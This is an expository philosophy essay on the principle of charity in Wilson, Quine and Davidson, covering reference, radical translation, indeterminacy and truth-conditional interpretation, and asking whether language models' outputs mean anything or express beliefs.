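# The Principle of Charity in Quine and Davidson, and the Meaning of Language Models' Outputs

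## Why an interpreter must assume something about what a speaker believes

The principle of charity is a rule for working out what a speaker means: other things equal, the interpreter should assume that the speaker is mostly right and mostly rational by the interpreter's own standards. Neil Wilson named the principle in 1959 and used it only to determine whom a proper name refers to. W. V. O. Quine then used it to test translations from an unknown language, and Donald Davidson made it a condition of understanding anyone. Teachers of critical thinking use the same phrase for answering an opponent's argument in its strongest form, but that requires already knowing what the argument's words mean, which is the problem the philosophers were addressing. Philosophers now face a version of that problem with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce fluent sentences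 even though it is unclear whether any speaker means something by them.

A sentence's truth conditions are the circumstances in which it would be true. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. A word's reference is the thing in the world that it picks out; "Gaul" refers to a region of ancient Europe. A propositional attitude is a state, such as belief, desire or intention, toward a proposition, which is something true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Donald Davidson* gives the example of one person who believes that there is eggplant for dinner and another who wants there to be.

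### The circle of belief and meaning

Philosophers call accepting a sentence as true "holding it true", and an onlooker can often detect this attitude without understanding a word the speaker says. Whether a person holds a sentence true depends on both what the sentence means as that person uses it and what the person believes. A woman holds "It is raining" true because the sentence means that it is raining and she believes that it is. The onlooker can observe only that she holds the sentence true, which results from the meaning and the belief together.

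Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, illustrates the difficulty with two kinds of sailing boat. A ketch and a yawl both have two masts but differ in where the small rear mast stands. If a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl," he may use "yawl" as everyone else does and have mistaken the boat, or he may have seen the boat correctly and use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. Davidson thinks the second explanation is more likely if your companion has good eyesight and a clear view.

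We favor the reading on which the companion uses "yawl" differently because we assume that a man with good eyes and a clear view will be right about the shape of a boat in front of him. Without that assumption, we could not choose between the readings, even if we listened for longer. If he calls every passing ketch a yawl for a whole afternoon, he may use the word unusually or he may have a settled misconception about how yawls carry their masts. Davidson accepted the consequence that, where others seem to think differently from us, no evidence can force an interpreter to attribute the difference to their beliefs rather than to their concepts.

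Davidson described a person's holding a sentence true as "the vector of two forces", meaning and belief. Someone who measures only the net force on an object cannot recover the two forces that produced it, because countless pairs add up to the same total. Likewise, different pairs of meaning and belief can lead a person to hold the same sentence true. If "yawl" meant lighthouse, and the companion believed that he was looking at a handsome lighthouse, he would have said the same thing. An interpreter rules out that reading only by assuming that he does not believe this.

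An interpreter who knew a speaker's beliefs could use them to work out what the speaker's words mean, but actions alone reveal beliefs only roughly. A man who opens an umbrella probably believes that it is raining, but he might do the same if he believed that it was about to rain, or that this was the heaviest rain since Tuesday. Davidson argues that an interpreter cannot draw such fine distinctions between beliefs without already understanding the speaker's words. The interpreter therefore cannot work out either the beliefs or the meanings without already knowing something about the other.

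People who share a language usually avoid this problem by assuming that the other person uses words as they do, and inferring the person's beliefs from the words. This assumption fails in the yawl case. An interpreter cannot rely on it with a stranger whose language may not be the interpreter's own, and must instead start by assuming a good deal about what the stranger believes. The disputes about charity are mostly about what to assume: that the speaker's beliefs are true, that they are coherent, or that they are the beliefs anyone would have in the speaker's position.

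### Wilson's case: whom does Charles mean by "Caesar"?

Wilson came to the principle of charity through metaphysics. As Siantonas (2023) explains in a history of the principle, Wilson wanted to do away with the idea of an individual considered apart from all its properties. Suppose Caesar and Brutus swapped all their properties. Wilson held that the world would be exactly as it is. On a theory that simply attaches each name to its own individual, it would be a different world, so Wilson needed another account of how a name comes to refer.

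He imagined a man called Charles who has made only five statements containing the name "Caesar". The interpreter understands every other word Charles uses but knows no Roman history. To find out whom Charles is talking about, the interpreter checks every individual in the universe against the five statements. Nobody fits all five, but one man fits four. The fifth is true of someone else, the husband of Boadicea, a British queen who rebelled against Rome about a century after Julius Caesar's death.

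| Charles's statement | If "Caesar" refers to Julius Caesar | If "Caesar" refers to Boadicea's husband |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar conquered Gaul | True | False |
| Caesar crossed the Rubicon | True | False |
| Caesar was murdered on the Ides of March | True | False |
| Caesar was addicted to the ablative absolute (a Latin construction) | True | False |
| Caesar was married to Boadicea | False | True |
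| Number true | 4 | 1 |

Wilson's principle of charity says that "Caesar" refers to whichever individual makes the most of Charles's five statements true. Four are true if the name refers to Julius Caesar, and only one is true if it refers to Boadicea's husband, so Charles is talking about Julius Caesar.

On this reading, Charles has a false belief, that Julius Caesar married Boadicea. The interpreter can identify the mistake because the other four statements have settled whom it concerns. The rival reading would give Charles one true belief about Boadicea's husband and four wildly false ones. Choosing a referent therefore decides both what the name means and which beliefs the statements express. The interpreter made that choice by assuming that Charles was mostly right and finding the referent that fit this assumption. If the rule had required every statement to be true, "Caesar" would have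 referred to nobody. Wilson's own rule has the same problem when two candidates tie, since he also describes the referent as the individual who satisfies more of the statements than any other does.

Wilson's rule addresses only a small part of the circle, because it covers only names. Charles's interpreter can count truths because the meanings of "conquered Gaul" and "crossed the Rubicon" are already known. Siantonas notes that Wilson was generous even in assuming this, since nobody now knows which river the Rubicon was. An interpreter facing a wholly unknown language would not understand any predicates, and so could not count truths this way.

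Wilson also did not justify the principle directly, but Siantonas suggests two justifications on his behalf. If use gives words their meaning, and Charles uses "Caesar" to talk about a man who conquered Gaul and crossed the Rubicon, then the best referent is whoever fits that use most closely. Alternatively, Charles's statements make up a small theory of Caesar, and each works like a stipulation: let "Caesar" refer to whoever conquered Gaul, and so on. Siantonas suspects that these two arguments are much the same. Both explain why a name should refer to whatever best fits what people say with it, a weaker claim than that speakers are generally well informed. The argument from use also assumes that Charles intends his sentences as reports about the past. If he were joking or writing a novel, it would not matter how many of them were true.

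Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, argues that Wilson meant the rule as an account of what reference is, not just as advice for guessing at a referent that something else has already fixed. On this reading, Wilson was asking what connects words to things, and he answered that a thing is the referent of a name because it makes more of the speaker's statements true than anything else would. A clear case in which the rule picks the wrong thing would refute this account, though the rule could still be useful as advice if it failed occasionally.

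Simple counting is the weakest part of Wilson's version. Charles made five statements, but he is committed to endlessly many more. In Jackman's example, anyone who accepts that John has exactly three dogs is also committed to his having more than one, more than two, fewer than four, and so on. Jackman therefore weighs commitments instead of counting them. One commitment outweighs another if the speaker, on learning that one of the two was false, would keep the first and give up the second. This could reverse the result in Wilson's case. Suppose Charles, told that no single man fits all five statements, replied that he had been talking about Boadicea's husband all along and withdrew the other four statements. On the weighted rule, he would have meant Boadicea's husband from the start, even though four of his five statements fit someone else.

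A deeper objection concerns whose beliefs should matter. In *Understanding proper names*, McKinsey counts Wilson among the philosophers who think a cluster of descriptions fixes a name's referent. McKinsey calls Wilson's theory individualistic because it considers only the individual speaker's state of mind and how that relates to the referent. On rival theories, a community's practice fixes the referent. Saul Kripke's best-known case supports these theories. In it, a person could still use "Gödel" to refer to the logician Kurt Gödel even if everything that person believed about Gödel were false of him and true of another man. By Wilson's count, the name would refer to the other man. Jackman thinks that a weighted rule, applied to a speaker's whole language at once, can handle such cases better than Wilson's original rule. But if Kripke is right, a speaker can refer to a thing while being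 wrong about nearly everything to do with it, provided the name was passed down to the speaker in the right way. That possibility matters a good deal for a language model, which has picked up every name it uses from people's writing.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large system of numerical weights that training adjusts little by little until the system does well at a chosen task. It operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that might come next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", it might give the highest probability to "be". To write a passage, the program adds a probable token to the sequence and repeats the computation on the longer sequence. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe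 two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a body of text and code that often contains trillions of words. The resulting model continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In post-training, developers train it further on sample prompts with suitable responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless answers.

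The argument that a machine cannot mean or believe anything because it only predicts tokens commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. It leaves out post-training, which optimises the model for things other than prediction, and it mistakes the task that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection shaped human beings for survival and reproduction, but that does not settle what they are doing when they talk. This reply removes one argument against meaning and belief in language models without giving any reason to think they have either.

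### Three questions about a model's text

When Charles says "Caesar was married to Boadicea", his interpreter has to decide whether he is using a name oddly or has a false belief. The interpreter takes for granted that Charles is using the name and that he has beliefs. Both are disputed when a chatbot produces the same sentence, so an interpreter who wants to know what it means has to ask separately whether it is using the name and whether it has beliefs.

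That output raises three separate questions. The first is whether the text means something, which includes whether "Caesar" refers to Caesar and whether the sentence has truth conditions, so that it is false rather than meaningless. The second is whether the model means something by the sentence, which would require a communicative intention, an intention to get an audience to recognise what one means. The third is whether the model has beliefs, such as the belief that Caesar had a British wife.

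Whether a sentence has a meaning, whether its speaker means something by it, and whether the speaker believes it are separate questions. A recorded announcement that the train is late is a meaningful English sentence, true or false depending on the train, but the loudspeaker means nothing by it and has no beliefs about trains. A liar means something by his words but does not believe it. The loudspeaker is an imperfect comparison for a language model, because a person recorded the announcement and presumably meant it. People wrote the text a model learned from, but models also produce sentences that appear nowhere in that text, and no human author meant those particular sentences.

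Philosophers who write about language models divide along the same lines. Millière and Buckner report that Emma Borg holds that a model's words can have their ordinary content because its use of them defers to a community of speakers, even though the model lacks the original intentionality (thoughts that are about things in their own right) that agency would require. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think this halfway position is unstable. In their view, anyone who correctly says that a chatbot answered a question is also committed to its having the beliefs and intentions that make answering an action. Philosophers therefore disagree about how far the three questions can have different answers, and treating them as one question from the start would settle that disagreement without argument.

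Wilson's rule by itself concerns only the words. If a chatbot had produced Charles's five sentences, the count would still be four to one for Julius Caesar, whether or not the chatbot believed any of them. But the argument from use that Siantonas offered for the rule treated the sentences as reports, and a report needs someone to make it. Davidson's version depends even more on the speaker, because its evidence is the sentences that the speaker holds true. If a language model holds nothing true, an interpreter who follows Davidson has no evidence to start from.

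## Quine's principle of charity: how a translator tests a translation

Wilson's interpreter understood everything Charles said except one name. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist who starts out understanding nothing. She has to translate the language of a people no outsider has met, with no interpreter and no related language to help her. She can observe only what stimulates the speakers' senses and how they respond. Quine called this task radical translation. Real linguists rarely face it in so pure a form, because they can usually find somebody who knows a little of both languages. Quine used the extreme case to separate what the evidence settles about a translation from what the translator adds.

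### Matching "Gavagai" to "Rabbit"

A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. She cannot check the guess just by listening. Suppose the language has three one-word sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The speaker volunteers them one at a time, so the linguist never learns that he would also have accepted "Animal" every time he said "Rabbit". To test her guess, she has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and record whether he assents, dissents or does neither.

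To do that, she must recognise when the speaker is saying yes. Gestures can mislead her, since Quine remarks that Turkish gestures are nearly the reverse of English ones. Suppose her questions usually get one of two replies, "Evet" or "Yok". She repeats the speaker's own statements back to him and notes which reply he gives. She also answers his remarks with each word and sees which leaves him calmer. If he more often replies "Evet" to his own statements, and is calmer when she says it, she takes it to mean yes, but she will reconsider if her later work goes badly. The first test already requires a little charity, because it works only if people generally stand by what they have just said.

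The linguist is trying to match what Quine called a sentence's affirmative stimulus meaning, which is the set of all stimulations that would prompt a particular speaker to assent to the sentence at a particular time. A visual stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eyes over some short period. Quine used patterns of light rather than rabbits because a good enough fake rabbit would prompt the same assent as a real one.

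"Prompt" has an exact sense here. A stimulation *s* prompts assent to a sentence if the speaker would dissent when asked after some other stimulation *s′*, and would then assent when asked again after *s*. The change of verdict shows that *s* made the difference. Without this condition, a speaker who assented all day to a sentence meaning that someone is away tracking a giraffe might seem to be prompted by whatever was in front of him. The negative stimulus meaning is the set of stimulations that would prompt dissent, and the full stimulus meaning is the affirmative and negative sets together, as a pair.

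"Rabbit" is a good translation of "Gavagai" if the stimulus meaning of "Gavagai" for the speaker is close to that of "Rabbit" for the linguist. Quine did not expect an exact match. A speaker might know of a local fly that hovers around rabbits, and say "Gavagai" on seeing it above a rustle in the grass, when the linguist would say nothing. We could say that the speaker knows a fact about flies, or that the fly has become part of what "Gavagai" means. Quine thought that no experiment, and not even a complete history of the language, would favour either description, and his response was that sometimes there is no fact to find out. Davidson later illustrated the same difficulty with his example of the ketch and the yawl.

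The method works best for what Quine called observation sentences, which speakers looking at the same scene nearly always agree on. "Red" fits this description better than "Rabbit", and "Bachelor" fits it very poorly, because whether people assent to "Bachelor" on seeing a man depends on what they have heard about him.

While the linguist is matching observation sentences, she can rarely conclude that a speaker is wrong. Her only evidence of what "Gavagai" means is what prompts speakers to assent to it, so a disagreement about rabbits counts against her translation. Charity about visible things is therefore part of the procedure before Quine states any principle. He let her dismiss a speaker's verdict as false if that kept her translations simple, but only sparingly. Once she has learned the language as a child would, she can "bicker with the native as a brother".

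### Finding "not", "and" and "or"

The linguist can also identify some logical words from assent and dissent alone. Quine gave a test for each.

| Word | Pattern that identifies it |
|---|---|
| "not" | Added to a short sentence the speaker assents to, it produces one he dissents from, and the reverse |
| "and" | He assents to the compound when, and only when, he assents to each part |
| "or" | He dissents from the compound when, and only when, he dissents from each part |

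Suppose the speakers sometimes put the syllable "ka" in front of a sentence. With a rabbit in view, a speaker assents to "Gavagai" and dissents from "Ka gavagai". When the linguist asks again with no rabbit in view, the speaker reverses both answers. If the same thing happens with other sentences, "ka" expresses negation, and Quine held that there is nothing more to understand about it. He restricted the tests to short sentences because anyone can lose track of a long one.

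These tests bear on a dispute in anthropology. Lucien Lévy-Bruhl, a French writer on what he called primitive thought, had proposed that some peoples have a "prelogical mentality". Quine took up the extreme version of this claim, that a people might accept sentences of the form "p and not p". Suppose the linguist has translated "bu" as "and", and a speaker assents to "Gavagai bu ka gavagai".

1. If "bu" means "and", he assents to "Gavagai" and he assents to "Ka gavagai".
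2. If "ka" means "not", then, since he assents to "Gavagai", he dissents from "Ka gavagai".
3. He would therefore both assent to and dissent from "Ka gavagai" under the same stimulation, which is impossible, since Quine counts a change of verdict under the same stimulation as a change in what the sentence means.

At least one of the two words therefore does not mean what the linguist thought. The people seemed to believe contradictions only because she mistranslated them. Quine wrote that "wanton translation" can make people sound as strange as one likes.

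Quine found the same reasoning in ordinary practice. The Spanish sentence "No hay nada" translates word for word as "There is not nothing", but sensible translators treat "no" and "nada" as two halves of a single negative. If an English speaker answers a question with "Yes and no", we suppose that he understands the question in two ways. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski avoided attributing contradictions to his subjects by varying his translation of a term from one occurrence to the next, and Edmund Leach objected to this. According to Quine, nobody had considered blaming the translation of the logical words instead, because complicated English equivalents for such common words would make translation unmanageable.

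### The maxim, and how far it reaches

Quine generalized from these cases that when someone seems to assert something startlingly false, the cause is probably a hidden difference of language. He wrote that "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". A footnote to this sentence cites Wilson's principle of charity.

The two rules differ more than the footnote suggests. Wilson's interpreter counts true statements, whereas Quine's linguist looks for absurd ones and treats each as a reason to recheck her translation. Her rule doesn't favor a translation that makes the speakers right about nine things in ten over one that makes them right about eight, as long as the extra mistakes aren't absurd.

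Quine allowed translations that attribute exotic beliefs. He considered a people who accept a certain sentence so firmly that no experience would change their minds, and a linguist who translates it as "All rabbits are men reincarnate". He allowed this as a bold step when every less exotic translation would make the dictionary much more complicated. The linguist can describe some other differences between peoples without attributing a strange belief. Quine mentions islanders who reportedly call pelicans their half-brothers. They have one short sentence that they accept in the presence of either a half-brother or a pelican, whereas English has no such sentence, and the linguist can establish this difference from their verdicts alone.

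Labinaz, in *Rationality in Linguistic Interpretation*, finds two answers in Quine to how much rationality the rule presumes. The words "beyond a certain point" suggest that people are usually rational, so a translator may sometimes conclude that a speaker really is being silly. The advice to impose our logic on speakers suggests that they are always rational, at least in logic. Labinaz treats these as two ends of a scale on which context determines the right place, and complains that Quine does not explain how. Forbidding only translations that make people deny obvious truths would still leave the answer dependent on context, because what is obvious varies with the person and the situation.

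The complaint is fair, but it is a bigger problem for a theory of rationality than for a translator, who can use a rule of suspicion without knowing exactly where suspicion should begin. It would matter more to Davidson, who extended charity from logic and obvious truths to a speaker's beliefs in general.

### Rival dictionaries

Observation sentences and a few logical words make up only a small part of a language. To translate the rest, the linguist divides what she has heard into recurring pieces, treats the pieces as words, and guesses their English equivalents. These guesses, which Quine called analytical hypotheses, form a dictionary and grammar that give an English translation for every sentence of the language, including many she could not test by observing rabbits.

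The linguist has good evidence that the whole sentence "Gavagai" matches the whole sentence "Rabbit", but it does not follow that the word "gavagai" refers to rabbits. It might refer to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or to parts of rabbits still attached to the animal. It might also name rabbithood, or the single scattered object made up of all the rabbits in the world. The speaker would assent in the same situations whichever of these the word meant. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of a rabbit and at a part of one.

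The translator could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But first she would also have to choose how to translate "is the same as".

| What the linguist translates | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | rabbit stage |
| The phrase she uses to ask about sameness | is the same as | is a stage of the same animal as |
| What the speaker accepts when she points twice at one rabbit | This rabbit is the same as that one | This rabbit stage is a stage of the same animal as that one |

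Both sentences in the bottom row are true, so the speaker's yes fits either dictionary and charity gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Quine held that, with further adjustments elsewhere, two such dictionaries could both fit everything the speakers say or would say, even though they give incompatible translations of many sentences. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

A linguist can be mistaken about when a speaker would assent to the sentence "Gavagai". But if two dictionaries agree with all the facts about when speakers would assent, and differ only in what they add to those facts, Quine thought that neither could be mistaken. This is a stronger claim than that a translator can never be certain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* states his conclusion that there is no fact of the matter about which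 translation is correct.

When a sentence is remote from observation, two dictionaries that fit the same evidence may translate it into English sentences of which one is true and the other false. A charitable linguist will prefer the dictionary that makes the speakers right. Her preference is sensible, but on Quine's view it does not uncover what they meant all along. He made the same point about linguists' habit of expecting a short word to refer to a whole rabbit and a longer phrase to refer to a rabbit part. The habit does no harm, he wrote, "unless mistaken for a substantive law of speech behavior", and the same warning applies to charity. It also follows that "likely" in Quine's maxim cannot always be taken literally. It can literally be more likely that a linguist has mistranslated "not" or "and" than that the speakers are silly, because she may have misjudged a pattern of assent. But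 when the evidence cannot decide between two dictionaries, there is no hidden error to be likely or unlikely, and the maxim can only recommend the more convenient dictionary.

Critics disputed Quine's inference from scanty evidence to the conclusion that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Dolan (1967) argued that the doctrine does not follow from the analysis Quine offered in its support. Quine also had no finished example of two complete rival dictionaries. He explained that producing them would require somebody to translate an entire language twice, and that known languages come with one established set of translations. He was confident that a change to the word for "same" could be balanced by changes elsewhere, but he did not demonstrate this for a whole language. The rabbit case shows convincingly that assent to whole sentences leaves the reference of single words open.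 The stronger claim, that whole sentences can have translations that contradict each other, rests on Quine's general argument that the evidence bears on few sentences.

### Can anyone disagree with us about logic?

Quine anticipated the objection that his treatment of prelogical peoples settles the matter by definition, since the linguist adopts tests on which nobody can accept a contradiction and then reports that nobody does. He replied that imposing our logic on speakers "would beg the question of prelogicality if there were a question to beg", and asked his critics what better tests they had. If speakers readily accept a sentence both with and without "ka", a critic who insists that "ka" means "not" needs a reason for that translation. The only evidence available is the speakers' pattern of assent, which counts against it.

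This is a strong answer to an anthropologist with a surprising report, but a weaker one to a logician who speaks our language and argues for giving up one of its logical laws. Quine extended the answer to that case in his *Philosophy of Logic* (1970). *Analyticity, Undeniability, and Truth* (2020) describes the resulting "deviant logician's predicament", in which a reformer who tries to deny a law of classical logic succeeds only in changing the subject. Quine's example was a logician who applies all the usual laws of "and" to "or", and vice versa. Nobody would credit this logician with astonishing beliefs, since he has just swapped the two words.

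The example is persuasive because only the words have changed, which is rare in real disputes about logic. Classical logic includes the law of excluded middle, on which every sentence of the form "p or not p" is true. Intuitionists, who tie mathematical truth to proof, decline to assert "p or not p" when nobody has proved or refuted "p". Quine's tests rule out a speaker who accepts a flat contradiction, but an intuitionist can pass them. His test for "or" determines when a speaker dissents from a compound, and someone with no verdict on "p" may also have no verdict on "not p" and "p or not p".

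Quine needed a further premise to answer the cautious logician, that a logical word loses its meaning when it loses one of its laws. He argued that people learn words such as "and" and "all" only from the sentences that contain them, and that dropping a law would unsettle the truth of so many of those sentences that nothing would be left to guide the word's use. By contrast, if physicists revised mechanics so that momentum was no longer proportional to velocity, he expected people to call it a change of theory rather than a change in the meaning of "momentum", because so many other statements help to fix that word's use.

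*Analyticity, Undeniability, and Truth* reports that many readers thought Quine was going back on his own principles, because he had earlier denied that any statement is true solely because of its meaning. He had also held that any belief, including a law of logic, is open to rational revision. Amanda Bryant argues that the conflict between this view and charitable translation disappears on analysis. *Word and Object* suggests one way to reconcile them. Quine saw no sharp line between learning something new about rabbits and changing what "Gavagai" means, so he had no ground for treating a change of meaning as less than a reasoned change of mind. People might have excellent reasons to change how they use "not". Logic could then change, although no translator could ever correctly report that a foreign people believes a plain contradiction.

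### Empathy in place of shared stimulation

By 1990 Quine had given up part of the first step, the comparison of stimulations. He now described a stimulation as the activation of some of a person's sensory receptors. The linguist and the speaker share no receptors, so they never undergo the same stimulation. Calling their stimulations similar would assume that their nerve endings are arranged alike, and such anatomical details should not matter to a translation.

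Quine had tried to avoid the problem in 1981 by defining observation sentences for one speaker at a time, as sentences on which the speaker gives the same verdict whenever the same receptors fire. But Lars Bergström pointed out in 1988 that a sentence could meet this condition for every speaker even if different speakers accepted it in different situations. A fisherman's "I just felt a nibble" is such a sentence. Davidson suggested locating the stimulus in the world, at the nearest cause that both people's responses share, such as the rabbit. Quine declined because he wanted to trace how evidence travels from the senses to science, and he found the notion of a shared situation too vague for that.

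Quine decided instead that translation could do without any comparison of stimulations. The linguist notices that the speaker said "Gavagai" where she, in his position, might have said "Rabbit". She then tries the word herself on similar occasions and looks for approval. Quine called the ability she relies on empathy. Parents use it when they judge a child's first words by which way the child is facing and how things look from there. People can do this without knowing any optics, much as they can recognise faces they could not describe. The linguist still uses empathy when she compiles her dictionary, but by then she is projecting her own habits of grammar and association onto the speaker, as well as her view of the scene.

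Quine now judged a translation by how smoothly conversation goes with it, how well it lets the linguist predict people's reactions, and how coherent and plausible it makes their testimony. By this standard, translations are better or worse rather than simply right or wrong. Charity still plays a part because a translation is worse if it makes the speakers sound foolish.

Even with empathy, the linguist needs to know what a speaker believes to work out what his words mean, and what his words mean to work out what he believes. Richard Grandy's principle of humanity relies on a similar kind of projection, and both raise the question of how much of her own outlook the linguist should keep when she imagines being in the speaker's place. If she keeps her own knowledge, she will see a fly over a rustle in the grass and have no inclination to say "Rabbit". She would say it at once with the speaker's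 knowledge, but to adopt that knowledge she must already know what he believes about flies.

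## Davidson's principle of charity: how an interpreter solves for meaning and belief together

Davidson proposed that an interpreter break the circle of belief and meaning by first assuming that the speaker's beliefs about his surroundings are mostly true. She can then work out what his sentences mean, use those meanings to learn more about his beliefs, and correct the assumption wherever it makes him look foolish. *Radical Interpretation* (1973) set out this procedure, and its title became the name for the task of working out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together, with no prior knowledge of either.

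Unlike Quine's linguist, Davidson's interpreter connects sentences with things in the world, such as rain and rabbits. She also wants more than a translation, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a translation may be into a language one does not understand. A person with the right manual could match every Turkish sentence with a Finnish one without understanding either language. Davidson's interpreter wants to know the conditions under which the speaker's sentences are true, and to state those conditions in words she already understands.

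### Deriving a truth condition from the parts of a sentence

A truth theory is a finite set of rules that yields, for every sentence of a language, the conditions under which it is true. The rules have to be finite in number because people learn a language in a limited time and can then understand endlessly many sentences they have never heard. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski showed how to construct such theories for the artificial languages of logic, and Davidson wanted to do the same for languages people speak. Ludwig (2011), in a chapter called *Donald Davidson*, gives six rules for a very small part of French:

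1. "Marie" refers to Mary.
2. "Jean" refers to John.
3. A name followed by "dort" is true if and only if the person it refers to is sleeping.
4. A name, "aime" and a second name are together true if and only if the first person loves the second.
5. "Ce n'est pas le cas que" followed by a sentence is true if and only if that sentence is not true.
6. Two sentences joined by "et" are together true if and only if each of them is true.

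The first four rules cover only six sentences, but the last two can be applied repeatedly, so the theory covers infinitely many sentences, including "Marie dort et ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie".

- By rule 6, it is true if and only if "Marie dort" is true and "Ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie" is true.
- By rules 3 and 1, "Marie dort" is true if and only if Mary is sleeping.
- By rule 5, the other half is true if and only if "Jean aime Marie" is not true.
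- By rules 4, 2 and 1, "Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if John loves Mary.
- The whole sentence is therefore true if and only if Mary is sleeping and John does not love Mary.

None of these steps mentions an object that is the meaning of "aime". Davidson thought such objects did not help explain what sentences mean. If we say that "Theaetetus" stands for a man and "flies" for the property of flying, we have a list of two things, and a list is neither true nor false. Adding a third thing to connect them gives a longer list. We need a rule for combining the words, and once we have it we can leave out the objects.

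The truth of most sentences in a living language also depends on who is speaking and when. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Davidson's philosophy of language, "Das ist weiss" is true when spoken by a given person at a given time if and only if the object that person is then indicating is white.

Tarski had required the right-hand side of each such statement to translate the sentence on the left. Davidson could not require this, because his interpreter does not yet know what translates what. At first he asked only that the statements be true. But "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is true, since snow is white and grass is green, and it does not give the meaning of the German sentence. Davidson replied that a theory with this result must contain a mistaken rule for "Schnee" or "weiss", and that the mistake would show up when someone pointed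 at snow and said "Das ist Schnee".

In 1976 John Foster and Brian Loar raised a difficulty that this reply does not resolve. Suppose we add a clause to rule 3, so that "Marie dort" is true if and only if Mary is sleeping and the earth moves. Because the earth always moves, the new rule gives the right result for every sleeper anyone could point to, yet a person who says "Marie dort" is not talking about the earth. Davidson hoped that the evidence available to a radical interpreter, and the principles she must apply to it, would exclude such rules.

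### Kurt and the rain

The interpreter's evidence is the sentences that speakers hold true. Davidson assumed that for each belief a speaker has, the speaker usually holds true a sentence that expresses it. In his example, a man called Kurt says "Es regnet".

| Stage | What the interpreter writes down |
|---|---|
| Observation | Kurt, a member of the German-speaking community, holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, and it is raining near him at noon on Saturday |
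| Generalisation | Any German speaker holds "Es regnet" true at a given time if and only if it is raining near that speaker at that time |
| Truth condition | "Es regnet", spoken by a German speaker at a given time, is true if and only if it is raining near that speaker at that time |

One observation on a wet Saturday does not support the generalisation, so the interpreter has to observe other speakers and other days, including dry ones. Even then the generalisation will hold only roughly, because Kurt may be in a room without windows or may mistake a lawn sprinkler for rain.

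The interpreter uses charity to get from the second line to the third, by assuming that people who can see the weather are right about it. She needs this assumption because the generalisation describes when people accept the sentence, whereas the truth condition describes when they would be right to accept it. If German speakers mistook rain for snow and "Es regnet" meant that it was snowing, the first two lines would be the same.

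Davidson's interpreter works through the language in three rounds. She begins with logic, looking for words that behave like "not", "and", "all", "some" and "is the same as", and for the division of simple sentences into names and predicates. Quine's tests of assent had identified only the first few of these. Davidson's interpreter reads the whole structure of modern logic into the language, which leaves less room for rival theories. She then turns to sentences that people accept or reject depending on the scene, such as "Es regnet" and "Das ist weiss". She finishes with sentences whose acceptance does not vary with the scene, including general laws, reports about the past and matters on which speakers disagree.

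Throughout, she writes rules like the six for French and uses them to predict which sentences people will accept next. If she has learned "weiss" from people pointing at snow and "Wolken" from people pointing at clouds, her rules give a truth condition for "Wolken sind weiss", and she can expect speakers to accept it. If they reject it, she has to change a rule or attribute an unexpected belief about clouds. She checks her lists of beliefs and meanings against each other and adjusts both until neither needs much correction.

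### Coherence and correspondence

Davidson later divided charity into two principles. The principle of coherence requires the interpreter to find a good deal of logical consistency in the speaker's thoughts. The principle of correspondence requires her to assume that he is responding to the same features of the world that she would in similar circumstances. She relies on coherence to find his words for "not" and "and", and on correspondence to connect "Es regnet" with rain.

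Coherence removes part of the difficulty about the moving earth. Most French speakers of the fifteenth century believed that the earth stood still, and they readily said "Marie dort". On the altered rule, what they said implied that the earth moves, so they contradicted themselves whenever they said someone was asleep. An interpreter who expects consistency will drop the extra clause. But she would have no such reason to drop "and two plus two is four", which nobody denies. She might prefer the shorter rule because it is simpler. Ludwig doubts that this is enough, because it is hard to see why the simplest theory that predicts speakers' behaviour must give their meanings.

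Correspondence is the more disputed half. Davidson's original reason for it was that the interpreter has to hold beliefs fixed to solve for meaning. Colin McGinn objected in *Charity, Interpretation, and Belief* (1977) that she could fix them just as well by assuming they are false. Suppose she decides that Kurt is always wrong about the weather. He accepts "Es regnet" when it rains, so she concludes that he believes it is not raining and that this is what the sentence means. His words for "not" and "and" still pass Quine's tests, which depend only on the pattern of his assent. This uncharitable reading makes Kurt consistent and fits everything he holds true, but it makes all his simple beliefs about rain false.

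One reply is that assuming a speaker is wrong usually does not settle what he believes. If a rabbit runs past and Kurt is wrong about what it is, he may think it is a cat, a stoat or a blowing hat, and the interpreter cannot use the rule to decide which. If she assumes that he is right, she has far fewer candidates. The rule does give a definite answer about rain, where there are only two possibilities, but then it makes his actions hard to explain. Kurt puts up his umbrella and brings in the washing when he accepts "Es regnet". If he believes then that it is not raining, he must want an umbrella in dry weather and want his washing left out in the rain. An interpreter could go on inventing strange desires for him, so this does not refute the uncharitable reading. McGinn's argument does show that the need to hold something fixed is not enough to justify charity, and that Davidson needed a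 further reason for holding truth fixed.

### Why the interpreter should not simply maximise agreement

The two halves of charity, treating a speaker's beliefs as true and treating him as rational, can conflict. Lepore and Ludwig (2004) imagine a man who aims an elephant gun at his refrigerator before he opens the door. His behaviour makes no sense if the interpreter assumes he is right about what is inside, so she makes him rational by attributing to him the false belief that something dangerous is in there.

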